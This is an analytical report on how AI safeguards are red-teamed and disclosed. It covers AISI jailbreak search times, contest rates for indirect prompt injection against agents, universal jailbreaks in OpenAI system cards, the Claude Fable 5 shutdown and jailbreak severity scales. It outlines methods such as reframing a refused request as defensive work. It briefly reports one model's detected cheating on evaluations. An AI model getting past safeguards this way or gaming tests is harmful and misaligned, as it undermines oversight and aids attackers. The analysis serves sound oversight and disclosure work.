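AISI found jailbreaks much more easily for many other harmful requests than for biological misuse. Some developers use misuse classifiers for only one category of harm and rely on refusal training for the rest. Developers can also block a category more strictly if it has few harmless uses. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, because a company's own staff may look for the same weaknesses as a criminal. Coverage can be uneven even within a category, and AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any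 jailbreak.

The strength of safeguards also varies between developers. Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes most of this difference to how much effort each company put into its defences and which of its systems got the strongest ones. More capable models are not necessarily better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

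Access matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A user can easily undo the refusal training and switch off any separate classifier, and the developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. Testers found bypasses for these models very quickly, in about the same time as for the less well-defended closed models. A single figure for "progress in safeguards" would therefore depend heavily on which models and harms AISI chose to include.

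### What readers cannot check without names

The 40-fold difference would suggest that safeguards had improved within six months if both systems came from the same developer, but if they came from different developers, the first might simply have invested less, and a similar gap might have existed at any time. This second explanation is a serious possibility, because AISI also found that two recent models from different providers needed very different amounts of expert time on biological misuse. Computer Weekly nevertheless reported that search time had risen "across multiple model generations", which suggests a longer trend than two unnamed systems can establish.

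Names would also let readers check which safeguards AISI had tested. AISI explains in an appendix that it tested some systems before release or with safeguards that differed from the public version's. If a model were named, readers could find out whether it was still on sale, compare the test with the system card, and see whether the developer had since added a classifier or fixed the weakness.

AISI also highlighted only one pair of the more than 30 systems it had studied, so readers cannot judge whether that pair was typical. It mentioned OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer safeguards as examples of what had produced the progress, but didn't connect either company to a search time. AISI states that the report aims to show broad trends, not to compare developers. The data support the claim that some systems became much harder to break, but are of little use to someone choosing a model.

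### The 2025 agent challenge

AISI took part in a more open comparison, the Gray Swan contest described earlier, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, AISI sponsored the contest alongside developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI and its American counterpart coordinated the judging, and AISI staff decided the final appeals.

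Participants attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. Some models were unreleased, so anonymity kept the developers' plans private during the contest. It probably also stopped participants from choosing targets by reputation. The organisers later published most of the names with the results. The paper shows that a public body and several developers can cooperate on a test and still let readers see how individual models did, including the sponsors' own.

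The 44 test scenarios covered leaks of private information, harmful aims that override an agent's rules, prohibited content and prohibited actions. The paper breaks the results down by type of attack. When participants hid instructions in outside material, they succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A company that lets an agent read incoming email can use these rates without seeing any working attacks.

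The total of more than 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts probably includes some that did not meet the rules. In one scenario, an agent was forbidden to write in French, and a participant was credited with a success for asking it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. Participants could appeal rejections by the automatic judges, but had no reason to challenge a wrongly accepted submission. The organisers used a stricter judge when they selected attacks for their later benchmark.

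That benchmark contains 4,700 attacks. Besides the shortened examples of attacks, the organisers published five sample scenarios and the instructions for their automatic judge. The paper describes a public release of the benchmark in one place, but elsewhere says the organisers intend to maintain it as a private leaderboard, with new attacks from future contests. The private leaderboard was meant to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training their models to resist only the known attacks. Running the existing attacks across the models cost about $1,000, so anyone with the full set could cheaply run it, whether to repeat the test independently or to attack a model.

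### Reports on named models

AISI was already naming models in single-model reports a year before its *Frontier AI Trends Report* withheld the names in a comparison of many systems, so its later naming of models was not a simple change of policy. It lists reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later, both written with the US institute. In April 2026 it reported on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and soon afterwards on those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September 2026 it also named GPT-6 Astra in a study of unsanctioned attacks in simulations, but that study concerns the model's own conduct, not people's attempts to jailbreak it.

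The GPT-5.5 report included a safeguard test, in which AISI found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* reports that experts took six hours to develop it, and that a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that OpenAI's fix worked.

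AISI's statement that the fix was unconfirmed is especially useful to readers, because a developer can truthfully announce that it has updated its safeguards even if no outsider has checked whether the update works. A customer could ask OpenAI for evidence about a particular weakness in a particular model, which nobody could do with the results for Green.

### OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes several rounds of testing by AISI. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, without appearing to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

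AISI had much more information than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Testers call this grey-box access because they can see part of how the system works. It helps them find weaknesses quickly, so an outsider would probably need more time than AISI did. AISI's earlier search times are not directly comparable, because the access and subject were different.

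| Model | Harm | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, earlier system | Biological | 10 minutes | The expert used a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours | The experts had to develop a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | AISI could not confirm the fix |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours | AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels |

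OpenAI writes that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and that AISI expects more testing to reveal similar ones. AISI's expectation is more informative about new attacks, because a developer can block known examples without removing the underlying weakness. OpenAI makes a firmer claim about the four private red-teaming organisations that began work on 3 June, saying it mitigated all of their findings before launch. It doesn't report that AISI confirmed the fixes for the jailbreaks AISI had found.

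These jailbreaks also belong to the class that OpenAI considers most serious. OpenAI explains in the same card that it worries less about jailbreaks for a single cyber task, because a serious attack needs dozens or hundreds of steps and finding a new jailbreak for each would take a lot of effort. AISI's universal jailbreaks supported long tasks, so they avoided much of that effort. OpenAI also has other defences, including account bans and identity checks for its most sensitive cyber features, so AISI's success in getting past the blocking system doesn't show that a criminal could have completed a major attack undetected.

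OpenAI ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. The jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks with the initial safeguards on, and on none after further fixes. OpenAI had used this same attack to guide its fixes, so the final 0% is evidence that they worked against a known attack. AISI's repeated successes are better evidence of how the safeguards handle unknown attacks.

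The card also supports AISI's earlier finding that biological safeguards tend to be stronger. On OpenAI's set of difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases, so it missed nearly four times as large a share in cyber. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that this can inconvenience harmless users. It gives no false positive rate beside the detection figures, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase comes from stricter blocking.

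OpenAI starts the card with six points it lists as the most important. One covers safeguard testing and mentions the computing effort, the external testers and the process for fixing reported jailbreaks, but not AISI's success in every round, which appears much further down. The card's section on safeguards is a summary of an internal report, and OpenAI removed details that might help attackers. But the number of AISI's rounds, the hours spent on each and the result of any retest would help an attacker very little.

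A separate AISI report could have supplied these facts. AISI published a report on GPT-5.5, but its list of posts has none with GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in the title, so the public has no similar report to compare with OpenAI's account. OpenAI was candid about AISI's main conclusion but decided how much of the evidence to include.

### The case for leaving names out

AISI needs developers' consent to test unreleased models or examine a safeguard's inner workings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, questioned this voluntary arrangement in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. A company embarrassed by results that name its model may refuse the next test, and AISI would then have less to report to anyone.

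This argument is weak for the May 2024 results, because AISI tested public models through the ordinary customer interface. Anonymity might have earned goodwill for later work, but AISI's experience with OpenAI suggests that it can name a model and keep its access. AISI named GPT-5.5 when it reported a universal jailbreak in spring 2026, and by July OpenAI had given it detailed access to GPT-5.6's safeguards. But OpenAI is only one company, and it invests heavily in safeguards. A developer whose model is vulnerable to a basic jailbreak has more to lose from a named result and may be less willing to cooperate.

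Anonymity may also make a report more candid. AISI could state that widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems without negotiating the wording with their developers. Reports on named models can come with conditions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. OpenAI's own summary of METR's work still mentions an unusually high rate of detected cheating on the tests, so the approval process did not remove all the bad news. But readers cannot tell what, if anything, the review changed. Because METR disclosed the review, they at least know to consider the possibility, and AISI could add a similar note to any named-model report that a developer had reviewed.

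The remaining concern is that naming models would direct attackers to the weak ones. For the weakest models, anonymity seems to offer little protection. If testing a known jailbreak takes 10 minutes per model, an attacker can try it on ten models in less than two hours. Names would help attackers more if the weakness took many hours to find, because they would know where a long search was likely to succeed. A novice who doesn't know the public jailbreaks, or can't judge the answers, might also benefit from a list of weak models.

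Test results are less useful to customers and policymakers when the models are not named. A hospital or bank cannot avoid the weakest model, and a legislator cannot ask its developer to explain the result. The names matter more because AISI found that safeguards depend mostly on a company's effort, which public pressure could affect. Leaving them out gives the most protection to the companies that made the least effort, and companies with stronger safeguards get no credit from an independent source.

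AISI could reduce the risk to users by naming a model only after the developer has fixed the reported weakness or an agreed deadline has passed. The published GPT-5.5 result included the model's name, the type of harm, the hours of expert work and the status of the fix, but not how the jailbreak worked. A deadline would not help much with open-weight models, because their developers cannot fix copies already in circulation. But users of these models can't count on a later fix, so they especially need to know which models are weak.

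## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown over a reported jailbreak

In spring 2026 AISI reported a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI kept the model on sale. In June Anthropic had to withdraw its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, from all customers over a jailbreak the company considered minor. The US government had acted on a report the public had not seen, so outsiders had to judge the decision from what the government and Anthropic said.

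### The claims at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and made Fable 5 available to the public. When Fable 5's misuse classifiers detect a request about hacking or dangerous biology, the request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. According to Anthropic's system card, this makes Fable 5 about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Someone who got past the classifiers completely could therefore obtain hacking help that no other public model offered.

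Anthropic published fairly detailed test results with the launch. SC Media, citing the system card, reports that participants in a bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but found two that worked on specific tasks. In a separate automated test, the attacking program had 400 turns and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones.

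The larger claim, "thousands of hours in total", comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which the company issued three days after the launch. The figure covers work by the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic doesn't break down the hours, so readers can't tell how many went to the final version of the safeguards or to cyber misuse.

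Anthropic also reported that requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes fallbacks on harmful requests. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions the safeguards wrongly disrupted, and the false positive rate remains unknown.

Anthropic had already told the public about the two task-specific jailbreaks and said it expected more narrow jailbreaks, so a report of another would not have contradicted any of its published results.

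### From launch to shutdown

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The hacker posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also argued that the hacker had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, which provide the main protection against the most serious risks.

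Refusal training is a safeguard too, so getting past it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though a much less serious one if the classifiers still work. Screenshots aren't enough to assess the reported jailbreak, because Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8 and a reader can't see which model wrote an answer. Anthropic can investigate because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It said a review of recent use found no case of anyone getting dangerous content past its safeguards, but outsiders can't verify this.

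The second claim came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

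On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

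The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The directive came less than a day after Amazon's calls.

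On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

### What the public knows about Amazon's report

Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government. The most detailed independent description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read it.

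According to Moussouris, the researchers gave the model open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused a request to look for security problems but complied when they asked for closely related defensive work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work that every capable model should support.

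Anthropic's first account of the reported jailbreak left out the detail that apparently mattered most to the White House. On 12 June, the company described a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Security staff use such code, called a proof of concept, to confirm that a flaw is real, but an attacker can build on it too. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who has spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the model's ability to produce such code seemed to be what alarmed the White House.

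The public learned much more about the jailbreak method than about how it was tested. Anthropic outlined the technique on the day of the shutdown (level 4 on the scale of detail), and three days later Moussouris's post included the wording of the prompts (level 5). Fable 5 was offline by then, so the disclosure put nobody at immediate risk through that model. But other facts stayed private, such as how many tasks the researchers tried and how often the technique worked. These would have helped readers judge the result and been of little use to an attacker.

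### The dispute, premise by premise

Both sides accept that Fable 5 did something its safeguards should have stopped, but they disagree over how much the failure mattered. Anthropic calls it a borderline bypass. Moussouris describes the report as being about "guardrail bypass techniques" and later writes that what it shows "is not a guardrail bypass", but her objection is to treating the behaviour as dangerous.

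Anthropic's main evidence is that weaker models could do the same. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one proof of concept. If this is right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new.

Anthropic named the models but did not publish the code and prompts that other people would need to repeat the test. It also did not give the number of attempts. A model that succeeds every time is far more useful to an attacker than one that succeeds once in 50 attempts, although both "can" produce the result. Stamos organised an open letter that also named other models able to do such work, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. The letter is good evidence that the general capability was common, but weaker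 evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read the report.

The government's argument was about what else the jailbreak might unlock. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, described it as a failure of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He found it hard to see how a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable could not be serious. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. If the technique gave access to Mythos's special abilities, it would not matter that GPT-5.5 could reproduce the examples in the report.

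No published evidence shows that the jailbreak unlocked capabilities unique to Mythos. Stamos said that Fable 5 could not be told to find every security bug in the Linux kernel, and that Amazon was not claiming it could. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. A direct test would be to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do and publish the bypass rate. Anthropic describes testing whether weaker models matched Fable 5's outputs, but does not describe a test of this kind. Its claim that the jailbreak was narrow is plausible and has some independent support, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

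Sacks said his post reflected what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand evidence on the technical question. He wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (New Kerala, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In its public statements, Anthropic does not address the alleged refusal. It stresses that the directive contained no specifics and that, up to 12 June, the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

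Even a narrow jailbreak might justify a recall if the model behind the safeguards is dangerous enough. Anthropic disagreed, arguing that this standard would stop all new releases across the industry because every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. AISI's findings support the claim about safeguards, since by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. But an official could accept that claim and still think that Mythos-class models need a stricter standard than the rest. Publishing Amazon's report would have informed this judgement about acceptable risk without settling it.

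The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reported that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner noted the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and questioned whether national security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the government. The public record does not show how much each factor mattered.

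### What the 99% figure covers

To end the ban, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

This bypass rate of under 1% covers one known technique and was measured by Anthropic, which also built the defence. It is weak evidence of how the defence would handle the next technique, just as OpenAI's 0% against its own known attack was weak evidence about the new ones AISI kept finding. Anthropic does not claim otherwise. But the subheading of Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* credits the company with blocking "nearly all known exploits", a far broader claim.

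Anthropic does not give the number of trials either. By the rule of three, supporting "over 99%" with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent attempts, all blocked, and more if any got through. How much the remainder matters depends on whether those answers are harmless, as Anthropic claims, but it has published no examples for readers to check.

Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and it comes without a bypass rate, a search time or a description of the tests. It also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved on them. If CAISI did hold this view of the old safeguards, its assessment weakens the case for the original order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department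 had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement confirms that the government approved the result, but not what its testers found.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It does not say how many more, so readers cannot tell whether the 99% comes from a precise classifier or a very broad one. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the fix made the model worse for people who repair software, as she had predicted. Anthropic's admission supports the direction of her claim, but neither she nor Anthropic measured the size of the effect.

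### The published categories and the safety margin

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to block, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity. The list has four categories and also includes topics the classifiers do not cover.

| Category | Intended treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block all requests | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems |
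| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find |
| Benign use | Allow | Debugging, fixing simple or known vulnerabilities, analysing logs |
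| Out of scope | Leave to other classifiers, or allow | Scams without malware, cheating in games, automated purchases |

Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary so that it also catches many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches a harmless task in this margin before it reaches a dangerous one. The method resembles lowering the threshold in the Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it argues that the jailbreaks reported up to 30 June had reached only the margin.

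Amazon's result only partly fits that argument when checked against the list. Anthropic defines finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk, so that part of the report falls within the margin. But exploit development is in the high-risk category, and Anthropic writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one proof of concept therefore looks like a small failure in an area the company intended to block, even if eight weaker models could have written the same code. The new classifier, added to block Amazon's technique, probably also blocks some fixing of simple or known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic defines as benign.

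Anthropic also wrote the detailed list after the dispute, when it already knew what Amazon had found. Most of the categories match a sensible reading of the risks, but a definition published before a test is better evidence of what a safeguard was supposed to do than one published afterwards.

The list helps attackers somewhat. It shows them which topics the cyber classifiers ignore. It also explains that whether a high-risk request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and with what permission, which could encourage attackers to invent a suitable story. But most experienced attackers would try that anyway, and they can map much of the boundary by experiment because Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request. The list describes what the classifiers should catch, not what they miss, so it reveals much less than a description of a weakness would.

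Users gain more, because a penetration tester can see that Fable 5 will refuse the job by design and choose another tool instead of spending a day rephrasing requests. A programmer whose debugging request falls back to a weaker model can recognise the mistake and report it. Outsiders can also measure the false positive rate that Anthropic left out by running a set of plainly benign tasks and counting the fallbacks. This test would show little about the low-risk category, because Anthropic says it will allow many of those requests and block many others, so neither result would count as an error.

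Anthropic later narrowed the margin in some areas. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and reported that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests, as Anthropic says, more than four in five of the earlier fallbacks had stopped requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. It gave no such figure for cyber. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the new model's cyber safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but did not give a rate.

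### What the episode did to incentives

Anthropic had done much of what advocates of openness ask for. It had let government testers attack the safeguards, published the two narrow jailbreaks from its bounty and warned that others would follow. A source close to the company told Axios that it had also notified the government of the launch several times without hearing an objection. The model still came off the market, which shows that a reported safeguard failure can make a product unavailable, at least for a few weeks, even if the developer publicly predicted that kind of failure.

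Other developers' conclusions will depend on whose account they believe. If Sacks is right, Anthropic lost Fable 5 because it refused to act, and the sensible response is to fix reported jailbreaks quickly and argue about them later. If Anthropic is right, an unpublished report of a minor failure was enough to shut down a model, and developers have reason to limit who can test theirs. The outcome fits both accounts. Sacks had written on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and it lifted the restriction after the company built the new classifier. But Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with its testers and computing power for joint research, so the fix may not have been enough by itself.

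Security experts made gloomier predictions. Stamos said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research", and others feared that developers would remove abilities defenders rely on, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In July Moussouris wrote that every US developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards. These experts work in security and want capable tools, and they had no data yet on how developers would respond.

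The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 system card nine days after the government lifted the controls and still disclosed that AISI had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks, which suggests the shutdown had not frightened the company into silence. The stricter cyber blocking in GPT-5.6 Sol fits Moussouris's prediction, but OpenAI's outside testers had started work before the shutdown, so much of this tightening was probably already under way.

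After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, announced a team to monitor reports around the clock and promised to tell the government quickly about significant findings. But Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's testing before release, although AISI had been able to test Mythos 5. Nothing published connects that decision to the shutdown.

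Outside reviewers may risk more than developers. After Anthropic asked Moussouris to assess Amazon's report, the administration, according to Axios, called her a "radical Democrat", although she serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. An expert who expects that treatment may decline to review the next disputed finding. No one has shown that this has happened. But the public had only one independent reader of the Amazon report, so losing even a few willing reviewers would matter.

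The episode also gives developers a reason to block too much. A successful jailbreak can lead to a government order within a day, while thousands of wrongly blocked debugging requests lead only to complaints. A developer that wants to avoid such an order will accept many false positives, particularly if nobody publishes the false positive rate. Anthropic accepted more false positives to build a new classifier against behaviour it had itself described as routine defensive work. By Anthropic's own account of the risk, the stricter safeguards added very little to public safety.

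The open letter's signatories asked for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026). Coordinated disclosure similarly gives the developer a private report and time to fix the weakness before anyone publishes it. Such a delay would have been risky if Amazon's technique had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, since attackers might have found it too. For a jailbreak that only reproduced what eight weaker models could do, a few days' delay would have done little harm, and the government could have used the time to run that comparison before issuing the order.

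## Severity ratings for jailbreaks

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about how serious a single jailbreak was. Anthropic called it borderline and the White House treated it as a national security threat, but they had no shared scale for comparing those judgements. Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, published its own in November. Both scales are for rating jailbreaks that defeat a model's cyber safeguards.

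A bypass rate can't replace a severity rating, which describes one jailbreak that has already worked. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results for named models, gives a 1.4% chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures measure how often the safeguards fail in the test, not how much an attacker gains when they do. A model with a bypass rate of 0.1% might have a single jailbreak that lets a novice attack a power grid, while a model with a rate of 30% might reveal only what a search engine would find.

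A developer could also publish a rating without publishing the jailbreak. For example, it could announce that a tester had found one jailbreak of medium severity and that it had fixed the problem by a certain date. This announcement would be at about level 2 on the scale of detail. Customers would learn that the safeguards had failed and how serious the developer thought the failure was, but attackers would learn almost nothing they could use, especially after the fix.

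### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer gives the jailbreak points on four axes, and the total determines the band.

The first axis, capability gain, rates from 0 to 4 how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. A jailbreak scores 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the model either produces work at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up real experts. Unreliable output lowers the score. For example, if the model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those three.

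The second axis is breadth, the number of targets or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. The third axis, ease of weaponization, covers the effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. The last axis, discoverability, is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

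Scorers using this system still need to know a jailbreak's bypass rate, or how often it succeeds. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first outline of the axes, from 30 June, in which a jailbreak scores high for weaponization if it works on the first or second try and low if it needs many retries. Anthropic never gave a bypass rate for the Fable 5 jailbreak.

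Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which gives a reason for adding the points. Risk is roughly the harm an attack would do multiplied by the chance that someone carries it out, and multiplying two quantities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, but with simple addition it would still get points for being broad, easy to use and public. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

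Reviewers may set the final rating above the total but not below it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: one output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with others. The rule stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing total, but the developer can still keep the total low by choosing low scores on the axes.

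The Fable 5 jailbreak shows how much a rating depends on the first axis, capability gain. Anthropic reported that weaker models could produce the same results, so by its own account the gain was zero and the rating would be CJS-0. Officials who believed the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos would have rated it 3 or 4. The scale shows where they disagree but doesn't settle who is right, because the score depends on whether the scorer considers only the outputs in the report or also the most dangerous outputs the technique could produce. Anthropic wrote the rule that makes the comparison with weaker models decisive after it had made that comparison publicly. The rule is still sensible, since blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little for safety.

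### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component that much business software uses. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find it, and scores that jailbreak at different times.

The model produces the same output in every version of the Log4Shell example, but the rating depends on whether other tools can find the flaw. In the versions set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can. The jailbreak would therefore give an attacker a way into a vast number of systems whose owners don't know they are exposed, so it gets a serious rating. In the present-day version, every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

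The example also shows why reviewers need to be able to raise a rating. If the jailbreak worked only for Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the total even in 2021. Anthropic's first reason for raising a rating covers this case because it applies to a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique behind it is narrow.

The floor can apply only to one assessment at one time, because if it were permanent, the 2021 rating could never fall to zero. A published rating therefore needs a date, just as a bypass rate needs a model version.

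### Does the discoverability axis reward secrecy?

A technique gets full marks for discoverability if it is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be. Anthropic gives a 0 to a technique that takes specialists months to find, and the draft's "and/or" means that a technique a trusted reporter keeps confidential also gets a 0. The July draft added confidentiality, since the outline of 30 June linked a low score only to specialist knowledge.

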